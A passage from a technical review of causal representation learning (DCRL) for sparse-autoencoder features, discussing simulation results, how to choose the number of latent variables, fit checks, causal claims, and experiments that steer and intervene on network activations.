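Zhang and colleagues first compared DCRL with the mixture-oracle method of Kivva and colleagues on Gaussian data, generated 100 times from each of three graphs with five latent variables. In all their simulations, each latent variable has two features of its own, and another $K$ features have several parents each. On a chain with 1,000 rows, DCRL's average SHD was 0.38 and the mixture-oracle method's was 23.66. With 10,000 rows, the figures were 0 and 21.7. The two graphs together have 27 edges, so a graph with no edges would have done almost as well as the mixture-oracle method.

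The available software approximates the hypothetical oracle by clustering. With five latent variables, it may have to separate 32 overlapping clusters. DCRL had an easier task because Zhang and colleagues gave it the right number of variables and the right kind of distribution. The result shows that this information is very useful when correct, but it doesn't show how well DCRL performs when given the wrong number of variables or kind of distribution.

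The second set of simulations used five larger graphs and three kinds of data, with 500 runs per setting. The table gives the average SHD for 7,000 rows and the sparser of two measurement graphs.

| Latent graph | Arrows between latent variables | Edges in both graphs | SHD, binary | SHD, counts | SHD, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 10 variables | 9 | 57 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tree, 10 variables | 9 | 57 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
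| 7 variables | 8 | 41 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 8 variables | 8 | 46 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 13 variables | 18 | 81 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

Gaussian data gave nearly perfect graphs. With binary data and 13 latent variables, about 14 errors remained, down from 22 with 3,000 rows. Thirteen binary variables have 8,192 joint states, more than the number of rows, so the poor estimates are not surprising.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors are small compared with the 81 edges, but most of those edges belong to the measurement graph, and the paper gives only the total SHD. If most of the 14 errors were among the 18 arrows between latent variables, the latent graph would be mostly wrong. At least some errors are probably among those arrows, because tripling the number of artificial rows raised the total from 14.1 to 18.2, and those rows can affect only the latent graph. The same concern applies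 to the seven-variable graph, which has 5.8 errors and only eight latent arrows.

### What this means for on/off features

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between binary and Gaussian data to discrete observations containing less information, but the strength of the simulated effects also contributes. A Gaussian feature with one parent shifts by three standard deviations when the parent turns on. A binary feature with one parent fires in 73% of rows when the parent is off and 95% when it is on. If the parent is on half the time, the best guess of its state from one such feature is right 93% of the time for Gaussian data and 61% for binary data.

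The binary features in the six-feature example, with rates of 10% and 90%, are much more informative than the simulated ones. Each gives about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine a parent that is on half the time, while a simulated binary feature gives about 0.07 bits. SAE features could fall anywhere in this range or below it. For example, if a latent variable is on in 10% of texts, and a feature fires in 30% of those and 1% of the others, the feature gives about 0.08 bits about the variable. This is roughly as much as a simulated feature gives, even though the feature looks quite specific.

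Each latent variable in the simulations has only four to seven child features. In a table of 100 features with five latent variables, each can have twenty or more, which compensates for considerable noise in the individual features. The simulations therefore give some reason to expect that 3,000 texts are enough to fit a few latent variables with many child features, but much less reason to trust a graph of a dozen variables inferred from on/off data.

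Counting how often a feature fires in each text would keep more information than binary data. In the table above, counts gave fewer errors for three of the five graphs and about the same number for the other two. But a Poisson distribution assumes that firings are scattered evenly through a text. SAE features often fire in runs, so their counts vary more than the model allows, and the fit may use an extra latent variable to account for the additional variation.

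### Exam times

The first real dataset comes from TIMSS 2019, an international mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues used the times 620 American eighth-graders spent on 29 questions. The latent variables are seven skills: four kinds of content (number, algebra, geometry, and data and probability) and three kinds of thinking (knowing, applying and reasoning).

The test's designers had recorded which subject area and which kind of thinking each question requires. Zhang and colleagues used this record as the measurement graph and switched off the penalty, so the analysis tests only the estimated state probabilities and the latent graph. In the estimated latent graph, knowing, applying and reasoning form a directed path. Number is linked to algebra and to data and probability, and data and probability is linked to all three kinds of thinking.

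Zhang and colleagues find this consistent with how pupils learn. But there is no known true graph to compare it with, and many other graphs could be explained equally well in terms of learning. Seven skills have 128 possible states, so there are fewer than five pupils per state on average. DCRL can produce a plausible graph from a small real dataset, but this is weak evidence that the graph is right.

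### Pictures of balls

Zhang and colleagues generated the seesaw pictures, so they know the true graph. Two balls, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each appear on a tray half the time. The left end of the seesaw goes up ($Z_3=1$) with probability 0.8 if both balls are present and 0.2 otherwise. A fourth ball is visible ($Z_4=1$) with probability 0.99 when the left end is up and never when it is down.

Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 images and reduced each to a 16-by-16 grid of on/off pixels, which gives 256 features. DCRL received only these pixels and the number 4, and it recovered the latent graph exactly. To see what each variable meant, they plotted its effect on every pixel. Two of the plots show a ball in one of the tray positions, one shows the left ball moving between its two positions, and the last shows the hidden ball's location. All the plots have some blur.

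The four states with $Z_4$ on and $Z_3$ off are impossible, which violates an assumption of both the identifiability theorem and stage III, because the proof that GES works requires every combination of values to become common in a large sample. The method's success despite this is encouraging for nested concepts, which have the same kind of impossible states, but the evidence comes from only one dataset.

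The result also depended on about 35 of the 10,000 images, the only ones in which $Z_3$ and $Z_4$ differ. If the two never differed, no method could tell which of them the tray balls affect directly. DCRL could use so few images because the pixels show almost without error which balls are where. With features that misfire as often as those in the simulations, the errors would hide these differences.

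### Choosing the number of latent variables

In all these experiments, DCRL was given the number of latent variables. If there are too few, the model has to merge distinct states or leave some of the dependence unexplained. If there are too many, it can split one variable into two or use the extra one for a pair of near-duplicate features. Zhang and colleagues suggest an information criterion designed for the latent variables as future work.

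An ordinary information criterion would not work well, because it would penalize the model for every entry in the table of state probabilities. Going from 10 to 11 latent variables adds 1,024 entries. With 3,000 rows, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) would favor the larger model only if the log-likelihood increased by about 4,100, before counting any new coefficients. If the eleventh variable simply extends a chain, it needs only two new probabilities, which would require an increase of about 8. It would be fairer to fit the latent graph for each $K$, recompute the likelihood with the probabilities that graph allows, and penalize the model only for those.

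*Endogeneity-Aware Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Multidomain Ordinal Assessments* (2026) shows that a model with too little structure can yield too few latent variables. It simulates a test with two blocks of 24 questions. Each block measures three latent skills, and the skills in one block depend strongly on those in the other. For a model that included this structure, a modified BIC selected three skills per block in all 100 runs. A model with one unstructured set of skills yielded four for the whole test instead of six.

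Lee and Gu use the singular values, which measure the sizes of the patterns in the smoothed table. Without noise, $K$ latent variables and the features' starting values produce at most $K+1$ patterns. The method therefore looks for the largest relative drop from one singular value $\sigma_k$ to the next:

$$\hat K=\Big(\arg\max_k\ \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{k+1}}\Big)-1.$$

In Lee and Gu's simulations, this method almost always chose the right number of latent variables when there were more than about 4,000 rows, and it was faster and more accurate than the alternatives they tried. But the standard version considers only values between a quarter and a half of the number of features. For 100 features, that requires at least 25 latent variables and a table of at least 33 million state probabilities. Lee and Gu's applications used far fewer variables: 5 for 264 pixels, 8 for 653 words and 7 for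 58 exam measurements. A researcher fitting DCRL would have to search small values too, where real data may not show one clear drop.

The application to words is the closest of these to a table of network features, since each row is a text and each column counts a word. When the model was fitted to 5,883 newsgroup posts, one of the eight latent variables in its lower layer was "sports", which merged the baseball and hockey groups. The model predicted new posts better than two other topic models of the same size. Its perplexity, roughly the number of likely candidates for each word, was 398, compared with 499 and 512. One of those two models reached 232 when it had 128 lower-layer variables instead of eight, but its topics then overlapped heavily. The value of $K$ that predicts best can therefore be much larger than the value that gives interpretable variables.

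Another approach estimates the number of states first. *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2021) starts with more latent classes than necessary and uses a penalty to remove those that the data do not support. From the remaining classes, it infers the number of on/off variables, which variables are prerequisites for others, and the measurement graph. This suits nested concepts because it does not require all $2^K$ states of $K$ variables to occur. If "animal" and "dog" are the only variables, it should find three classes, and the absence of the fourth, "dog" without "animal", shows that "animal" includes "dog".

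## Checking the fit, and why a good fit is not enough

DCRL produces latent variables and a graph from any table, even if no hidden states generated the data. When Zhang and colleagues analysed the exam times, they judged the graph by whether it made sense as an account of learning. The main text of their paper reports no predictions for pupils left out of the fit. Such predictions are one of several checks that can expose a bad model without any intervention.

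### Checks that need only data

The most general check is to compute the probability that the fitted model assigns to new texts and compare it with the probability under simpler models. For the six-feature example, we can calculate these values in advance. On 1,000 new texts, the true model has an average log-likelihood of −2,974, compared with −4,106 for a model with independent features and about −3,250 for a model with a single on/off variable. The features therefore depend on each other, and one variable cannot account for all of the dependence. If a model with five latent variables predicts new texts no better than a model with two, the extra three mostly describe noise.

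A continuous factor model is harder to outperform. In the earlier formality example, the graded model and the on/off model agreed exactly on any three features. With four features, the graded model would score only about 6 higher on 1,000 new texts, give or take 3. With ten features, it would score about 130 higher. If a continuous model scores much higher on real data, the on/off variables probably mark ranges on a continuous scale.

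To find out where a model fails, we can sample an artificial table from it and compare how often groups of features fire together in that table and in the real one. Checking only pairs may not be enough, because flu and the milder illness in the clinic example differed only in how often all three symptoms occurred together. A hundred features form 161,700 triples, so even a correct model will miss the observed frequency of some triples by chance. We should therefore compare the number of misses in the real table with the number in other tables sampled from the model.

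DCRL also assumes that features are independent once the latent state is known. Dependence within a state can indicate duplicate features, a missing latent variable, or a graded variable that the model treats as on or off. Measuring this dependence takes care because we can't observe the states directly. Suppose we count a text as legal whenever at least two of features 1, 3 and 5 fire. Features 1 and 3 then never fire together in texts counted as non-legal, although they do in 1% of texts that really are non-legal, so the sorting rule creates a negative correlation. We can sort an artificial table by the same rule to see how much of the correlation comes from the rule.

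Repeating the fit tests its stability. Using a different half of the texts can reveal variables that arose by chance, changing the random seed can reveal local maxima, and using a different SAE can reveal artifacts of the dictionary. Separate SAEs have different features, so their latent variables have to be matched by comparing the texts for which each variable is on. Stability is limited evidence, though, because a variable for text length may appear in every run if half the texts in the collection are short and half are long.

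Shuffling each column of the table separately keeps every firing rate but destroys all dependence between features. If fitting the model to the shuffled table still produces latent variables that look as convincing as the original ones, the originals are weak evidence of real structure. A more restricted shuffle can test a particular explanation. Shuffling only among texts of the same length preserves whatever dependence length creates, so a latent variable that still appears after this shuffle probably represents length. Shuffling features 2, 4 and 6 between rows as a block preserves both latent variables of the example but removes the link between them.

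The name given to a latent variable must be tested separately. A researcher might read the texts for which $Z_1$ is probably on, name it "legal text", and ask people to classify new texts without seeing the features. The new texts should include many where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ differ, such as a recipe that says the oven must be hot. Suppose the researcher had wrongly named $Z_1$ "states an obligation", which describes $Z_2$. The name would still match $Z_1$ in 80% of texts, because the two variables have the same value in 80% of them, and would fail only where they differ.

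Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure. If a description predicts when a feature fires on new text, we know that it can tell those texts apart from others, but not what the feature does in the network.

### Three explanations with the same fit

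A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about what causes what. In the six-feature example, a model with an arrow from $Z_1$ (legal) to $Z_2$ (obligation) can assign every possible row of the table the same probability as a model with the arrow reversed. The two models then have the same held-out likelihood, pair and triple rates, and correlations within each state.

They differ once we set a variable from outside. If legal status affects obligations, setting $Z_1=1$ turns $Z_2$ on in 80% of texts, so feature 2 fires in

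$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74,$$

or 74% of them. If obligations affect legal status instead, setting $Z_1=1$ does nothing to $Z_2$, which stays on in 44% of texts. Feature 2 then fires at its usual rate:

$$0.44\times0.9+0.56\times0.1=0.452.$$

There may also be no arrow between the two variables. Suppose 40% of the texts come from a government website. Of these, 85% are legal texts and 92% state an obligation, compared with 10% and 12% of the other texts. If the two properties are independent within each source, the four latent states have exactly the same probabilities as before. The correlation then comes entirely from the source of the texts, and setting either variable does not change the other.

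| | Legal → obligation | Obligation → legal | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 fires when we observe $Z_1=1$ | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Feature 2 fires under $do(Z_1=1)$ | 74% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Feature 1 fires when we observe $Z_2=1$ | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Feature 1 fires under $do(Z_2=1)$ | 42% | 68% | 42% |

A small experiment would help to choose between these explanations, while a million more texts would not. In 50 texts with $Z_1$ set to 1, feature 2 would fire about 37 times if legal status affects obligations and about 23 times if it does not. Setting $Z_2$ would then distinguish between the two remaining explanations.

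False links from filtered rows and false variables from near-duplicate features can also fit the data well.

### What the identifiability theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 recovers the latent structure without interventions, but it determines the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence, so it does not conflict with the point above about the two arrows.

The shared source is more troubling. The data it produces meet every statistical condition of the theorem, and DCRL would correctly find that $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are dependent. The mistake is to infer from this that one affects the other. That inference also requires that no variable outside the graph affects two of the variables in it. Zhang and colleagues assume this implicitly, because they start from a causal graph and derive the distribution of the data from it.

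The theorem's conclusion therefore holds if its assumptions do, and we can check some of those assumptions with data alone. Leftover correlation, for instance, is evidence that features are not independent within a state. But the table in the shared-source example does not show the missing cause. Finding it would require an intervention or a record of where each text came from.

When the features come from a neural network, there is also the possibility that legal status and obligations are linked in the texts but the network does not use that link, as in the football example.

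### Features that track a property without controlling it

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to have no effect. They trained two-layer language models on artificial languages and trained SAEs on the output of the first layer. One of the languages consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, so a model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid.

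Menon and colleagues found an SAE feature that fired exactly when one more expression was needed. If the model relied on this feature, forcing it on should make the model stop after one expression. They tested unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model added exactly the number needed whether they fixed the feature at its largest positive value, at zero or at the corresponding negative value. In a simple version of English, they fixed a feature for adjectives at ten different values, and the proportions of adjectives and of grammatical sentences hardly changed.

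These results show that a feature can match a property closely while the output does not depend on that feature alone. A latent variable fitted to several such features could pass every check on held-out texts. The results do not show that the network fails to count, since the second layer received only the SAE's reconstruction and must have obtained the count from other features or recomputed it from the tokens.

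Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training that rewards predictable effects on the output, and the resulting features often did influence the output in an interpretable way. According to the review in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe features by their effects on the output, because descriptions based on inputs fail to capture those effects. Arad and colleagues found that features that score well on their inputs rarely score well on their outputs too.

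Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied larger models, where the features had effects, though not always the ones their labels suggested. In Qwen3-1.7B, they picked a feature that fires most strongly on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions" and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then added different multiples of its direction while the model answered eight questions about itself, 12 times each at every multiple.

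| Multiple of the direction | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

If the label described what the feature does, strengthening the feature should not remove the disclaimers. At +500, however, the model began to talk about being deep in contemplation instead of giving them. Only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so part of the change is due to a general degradation of the model's output.

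The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where steering against a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as the feature's label would predict. But it also made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, up from 5.6%, and nearly all of these answers were fluent. The label was partly right but left out a large effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch from one style to another, so this evidence does not show that such switches are common.

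Their other experiment matters more for latent variables because it concerns a group of features. Weakening any one of three features related to philosophy and self-description on its own, at a multiple of −500, left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Weakening all three together turned 7 of 72 answers into templates filled with meaningless codes. The same happened in 6 of 2,400 answers when they added random directions that disturbed the activation by a similar amount, and in none of 360 answers with five other groups of three features.

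Testing features one at a time can therefore miss what they do together. The evidence for a joint effect is weaker when the comparison is a single feature pushed twice as hard, which produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers. With such small numbers, that difference could be partly due to chance.

Association can still help find features. In each of the three models Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined, weakening a highly ranked feature cut the style of answer associated with it to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate. The ranking found features that affected the models' answers, but interventions were needed to learn what those features did.

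### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy is a more general way to match claims to evidence. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) describes its three levels. Association concerns what we see, such as that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if we change something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If we can use a model to answer counterfactual questions, we can also use it to answer the other two kinds, but we cannot settle questions about interventions from association alone.

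*What's your Use Case?*, an earlier taxonomy, used the hierarchy to classify claims about how language models work internally. Joshi and colleagues develop the idea and illustrate it with models refusing harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
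| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would a certain change have made the model refuse? | The change would have worked on this run |

None of these results shows that the activations are the only mechanism for refusal, since the network may be able to produce the same output in other ways. An intervention that works on one set of prompts may also fail against a new kind of attack.

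Every check in the first part of this section is at the level of association, and the comparison of 74% with 45.2% is at the level of intervention. The six-feature example also shows why interventions are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose legal status affects whether a text states an obligation, and we want the probability that a non-legal text with no obligation would have stated one if it had been legal. Under intervention, 80% of texts state an obligation when we make them legal and 20% do when we make them non-legal. These figures are compatible with any probability from 75% to 100%. It is 75% if becoming legal never removes an obligation, and 100% if becoming legal removes the obligation from every text that had one.

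This problem is easier in neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Whether the rerun gives a true counterfactual depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, so Joshi and colleagues list this question as a topic for research.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. About half could be read as belonging to a higher level than the method behind them. The result of this pilot study depends on how one reads ordinary verbs, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings. For example, Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as potentially causal, but many researchers may use it to mean only that a property can be read from the activations.

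Some uses of a latent variable do not require a causal claim. A company that wants to flag legal documents needs only a variable that reliably picks them out, whatever its role in the network. Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability research should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of texts may not carry over to another unless the evidence rules out other explanations that work equally well on the first. In the shared-source example, $Z_1$ would predict obligations well on the original mix of websites but not on a different one.

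### Turning correlations into things

In their essay *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Ben Recht raise a deeper objection about reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Their main example comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's history of intelligence testing. Early psychometricians used factor analysis to summarise the correlations among many test scores in a single number, $g$. They named it intelligence and then used it to explain the scores they had calculated it from.

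The essay notes that the same calculation works on any collection of measurements, even a mix of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. It describes SAEs as a modern form of factor analysis and objects to researchers now asking language models to name the results. In one published example, the label for the word "In" was a space followed by a capital T or D. In *Language Models and Automated Reification*, a shorter post about the essay, Recht argues that a fluent explanation of a factor can feel like a discovery even though nobody has done the work of interpreting it.

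The essay's criticism applies even more directly to DCRL than to SAEs, because DCRL grew partly out of psychometrics and its first real application was a school test. Comparing the fit with shuffled data is only a limited defence. It can show that the features are correlated, but according to the essay, which follows the psychologist Paul Meehl, everything in human affairs is correlated with everything else. If the same is true of features in a network, almost any latent variable will fit the real table better than a shuffled one once there are enough texts.

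Identifiability is a somewhat better answer, because if DCRL's assumptions hold, different researchers will find the same variables, which is not true of ordinary factor analysis. But agreement does not make a variable real. In the formality example, everyone could agree on an on/off variable that only divides a continuous scale.

Before the essay appeared, Joshi and colleagues had suggested a more modest view of what such methods recover. They treat identifiability as a matter of which relationships stay the same across all the models that fit the evidence, and latent variables as convenient coordinates for describing those relationships. Different interactions with a system can reveal different structure. For example, two pieces of iron may look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A researcher who takes this view can claim that certain changes have predictable results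 without claiming that "legal text" exists as an object inside the network.

Intervention is the best reply to the charge of reification, because the claim can fail the test. Psychometricians had no way to set a pupil's $g$ and see which scores changed, but a researcher can change a network's activations. The essay questions whether even this is enough, citing Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic's researchers manipulated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model claimed to be the bridge. The essay describes this as controlling the model rather than interpreting it.

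That criticism has some force, since a single striking change in behaviour is consistent with many accounts of what the feature is. A fitted DCRL model makes predictions that are harder to satisfy. If legal status affects obligations, then $do(Z_1=1)$ should make features 1, 3 and 5 fire in 90% of texts and features 2, 4 and 6 in 74%, while $do(Z_2=1)$ should leave features 1, 3 and 5 at 42%. There would be no reason to expect a model that only summarises correlations to get all of these right. The name "legal text" would still need a separate test, using legal texts that state no obligation and non-legal texts that do.

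## Intervening on an inferred latent variable

The prediction that feature 2 fires in 74% of texts under $do(Z_1=1)$ assumes that we can set $Z_1$, but a network has no unit that stores it. Zhang and colleagues treat features as effects of the latent variables, so forcing features 1, 3 and 5 on would not change $Z_1$. According to the fitted model, $Z_1$ would still be on in 40% of texts, and features 2, 4 and 6 would fire as often as before.

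Editing features can nevertheless change what a network does. To use such an edit as evidence about $Z_1$, a researcher has to specify what in the network could correspond to $Z_1$, and where the network could implement an arrow between two latent variables.

### What an arrow can mean inside a network

The SAE computes all six features in parallel from the same activation, so none of them can influence another during a single forward pass (one run from input to output). This also holds for features at different positions in the text, because information moves between positions only on its way to a higher layer.

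Editing the activation can still change several features at once. Adding $\delta d_1$ to $h$ raises the encoder's input for feature 2 by $\delta\,(w_2\cdot d_1)$, where $w_2$ is the row of encoder weights for feature 2. If $w_2\cdot d_1 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 20$, the input rises by 2. This can happen with any two features whose vectors overlap, so the change is not evidence of a causal arrow from feature 1 to feature 2.

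An arrow from $Z_1$ (legal) to $Z_2$ (obligation) must therefore describe something else. It may describe the texts, since people state obligations when they write legal documents. It may describe earlier computation, in which the network detects that a text is legal and uses this to determine whether the text states an obligation. Or it may describe text generation, in which the legal features influence the next words, those words become input, and the obligation features fire a few tokens later.

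A network's estimate of one property can affect its estimate of another even if the first property doesn't affect the second in the documents. In the example where both properties depend on which website a text came from, legal status has no effect on obligations. A network that models text well should still predict an obligation in 80% of the texts it classifies as legal, and should use an obligation as evidence that a text is legal. The two estimates can affect each other without a cycle, because an early estimate of each property can feed into a later estimate of the other. Experiments on activations therefore test how the network uses its estimates, but they can't show whether legal status causes obligations in the documents.

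### Changing the input

One way to intervene is to rewrite a text so that only the property of interest changes. For example, the hotel notice "Guests must leave by noon" could become the lease clause "The lessee shall vacate the premises by noon". Both state an obligation, but only the second is legal text. If the measurement graph is right, features 1, 3 and 5 should fire in about 90% of the rewritten texts, up from 10%, and features 2, 4 and 6 should not change.

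Rewriting the text tests the measurement graph well but the latent graph poorly. The writer has to decide whether turning it into legal text should also add obligations. Keeping the obligations fixed blocks the arrow under study, but if the writer is free to add them, the result reflects the writer's habits. The rewritten text is also more formal than the original, so the features may be responding to formality.

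Templates avoid some of this. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". It describes each prompt by the repeated name, the other name, and the order of the two. Any one of these can change while the others stay fixed, but no such template exists for "legal text".

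### Replacing activations at an earlier layer

To test the network's own computation, the researcher has to change something before the SAE's layer. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two texts and copies part of the activation from the source text into the run on the base text. Suppose the source is a legal text and the base is not. If features 1, 3 and 5 become active after the copy, the copied part contained information that the network uses to compute them.

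Copying the whole activation would also bring over the source's topic, language and obligations. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding directions that control grammatical properties, copies only the component along one direction $a$ of length 1:

$$h'_{\text{base}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big[(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\cdot a\big]\,a .$$

If the base activation has a component of 0.5 along $a$ and the source has 3, the edit adds $2.5a$ and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged.

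The result depends on finding a good direction $a$. A direction that carries both legal status and obligation would switch on all six features, which would look like an arrow between the two variables. Matching positions between texts is also difficult. *CausalGym* lines up two sentences by the last token of each part of a shared template, but two ordinary documents have no matching parts. A researcher could instead copy an average over the source text, but the network may never produce that vector at any single position.

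### Editing the child features together

The remaining way uses the fitted model most directly. Let $C_k$ be the set of child features of $Z_k$. For each child feature, the fit gives the difference in average strength between $Z_k$ on and $Z_k$ off with the other latent variables held fixed:

$$\Delta_{jk}=\sum_{z_{-k}}P(z_{-k})\Big(E[x_j\mid Z_k=1,z_{-k}]-E[x_j\mid Z_k=0,z_{-k}]\Big).$$

The edit adds every child feature's decoder direction in proportion to that difference:

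$$h'=h+\alpha\sum_{j\in C_k}\Delta_{jk}\,d_j .$$

With $\alpha=1$, the edit moves the group by the average difference between off and on, and with $\alpha=-1$ it moves it back. If the table holds only on/off entries, the researcher also needs each feature's average strength when it fires. Suppose this is 2.5 for feature 1, and the feature's firing rate rises from 10% to 90% when $Z_1$ comes on. Then $\Delta_{11}=0.8\times2.5=2$.

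Adding a fixed amount makes little sense if the feature is already on. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead set a feature to a chosen value, decode the edited code, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that any change in behaviour comes from the edit. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, setting feature $j$ to the value $t_j$ is the same as adding $(t_j-x_j)d_j$ to the activation.

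Setting values also lets the researcher imitate a legal text more closely. The average edit gives every text the same increase, but in the fitted model all three child features fire in only 73% of legal texts, and exactly two fire in another 24%. To reproduce this variation, the researcher can draw a new value for each child feature in each text from that feature's fitted distribution given that $Z_1$ is on.

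Features 2, 4 and 6 at the edited layer can't serve as the outcome, since they can change only through overlapping vectors. The researcher has to measure features in later layers or the text the network writes. To measure the original six features, the researcher can let the edited network write a continuation and then run the unedited network on that continuation alone. If obligation features fire more often there, the legal features influenced what the network wrote about obligations.

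The edit changes effects of $Z_1$, so it can substitute for $do(Z_1=1)$ only if later layers use the group to represent that the text is legal. They may not, even when the latent variable describes the texts perfectly.

### Activations the network never produces

An edit can also produce an activation unlike any the network computes by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows in theory and in experiments that common interventions often do this. Grant, Han and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which do not change the behaviour of the layers in question, from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways and cause normally dormant behaviour.

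A pernicious departure could arise as follows. Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds up the strengths of features 1, 3 and 5, subtracts 10, and outputs the result if it is positive. On natural texts the sum never exceeds 9, so the neuron never fires. An edit that raises the sum to 14 makes it output 4, and if the neuron promotes the word "shall", the network starts generating obligations. The edit works reliably, but through a pathway that the network does not use on real legal texts.

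Keeping each child feature within its natural range would keep their sum at a natural level here only if the combination of values were natural too. Drawing the values from the fitted model helps make the combination natural, but it doesn't account for how the child features combine with the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues modify a training loss to keep intervened activations closer to the natural distribution, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk of harmful departures from it.

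Switching a property off provides a further check. If the child features represent that a natural text is legal, resetting them to values typical of non-legal texts should make the network write fewer obligations. A pathway that is already inactive on natural texts can't cause that drop by being switched off. An unnatural activation might still cause it, so the result is stronger evidence when the edited values often occur in non-legal texts.

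### Side effects of editing features

Even an edit of ordinary size can change more than its target. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this with features that looked cleanly separated. They studied SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 382,000 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could set the correlation between two of these concepts. Most features predicted only one concept, but recovering a concept as well as possible usually took about ten features.

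Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest strength in the training data. Classifiers on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. If $\Delta_{i\to j}$ is the change in value $j$ from steering the feature for value $i$, the selectivity score is

$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{i\to j}|},$$

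where the sum covers the values of the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of SAE, two levels of correlation and the two models.

A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so the typical side effect is only about half the size of the intended one, but the intervention is still far from selective. This may be partly due to the dose, since five times the maximum is well outside the natural range.

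When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the effect on the target's log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every setting. The side effects came from the individual features rather than from interactions between them. This result may not extend to every group of features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that weakening three philosophy features together had an effect that weakening any one of them at the same dose did not.

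If effects do add up, editing a whole group of child features can reduce side effects. Suppose that pushing any one of three child features by one unit has the same wanted effect, and that their side effects are equal in size but unrelated to one another. Pushing all three by a third of a unit gives the same wanted effect, but the combined side effect is only $1/\sqrt3$, or 58%, as large as that of pushing one feature by one unit. Grouping does not reduce a side effect that the child features share.

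Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026) try to reduce side effects by changing the dictionary. They prove an upper bound on the unwanted part of an intervention. The bound grows with the square of the dose and with the average squared overlap between feature directions. Overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. Their SAE has 65,536 directions for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so even in the best arrangement two directions typically overlap by about 0.02. A dose of 200, which they chose for their experiments, would then change the component along another direction by about 4.

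They trained the SAE with a penalty on overlap and then fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. They then found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another in 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and the network's accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In another swap, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that fires on aquariums and fish tanks. The resulting answer was about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct result, 624 pages, so the effect of a feature can depend heavily on its context.

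The benefit was less consistent on other measures. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty kept the edited answers somewhat closer to the originals in both wording and active features, but the two weaker penalties left them further away. Preserving the arithmetic is also a fairly easy test because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a name has no bearing on the sum. Because they fine-tuned the language model around its SAE, the experiment provides little evidence about how cleanly one can edit a network that has not been fine-tuned this way.

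For unmodified networks, it would help to know which features have wide side effects before intervening on them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four models by adding one unit of the feature's direction at the last token of a text. A feature is stable if it changes the output scores in a consistent direction from text to text. Duan measured side effects by counting how many later-layer features moved by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the change in the output.

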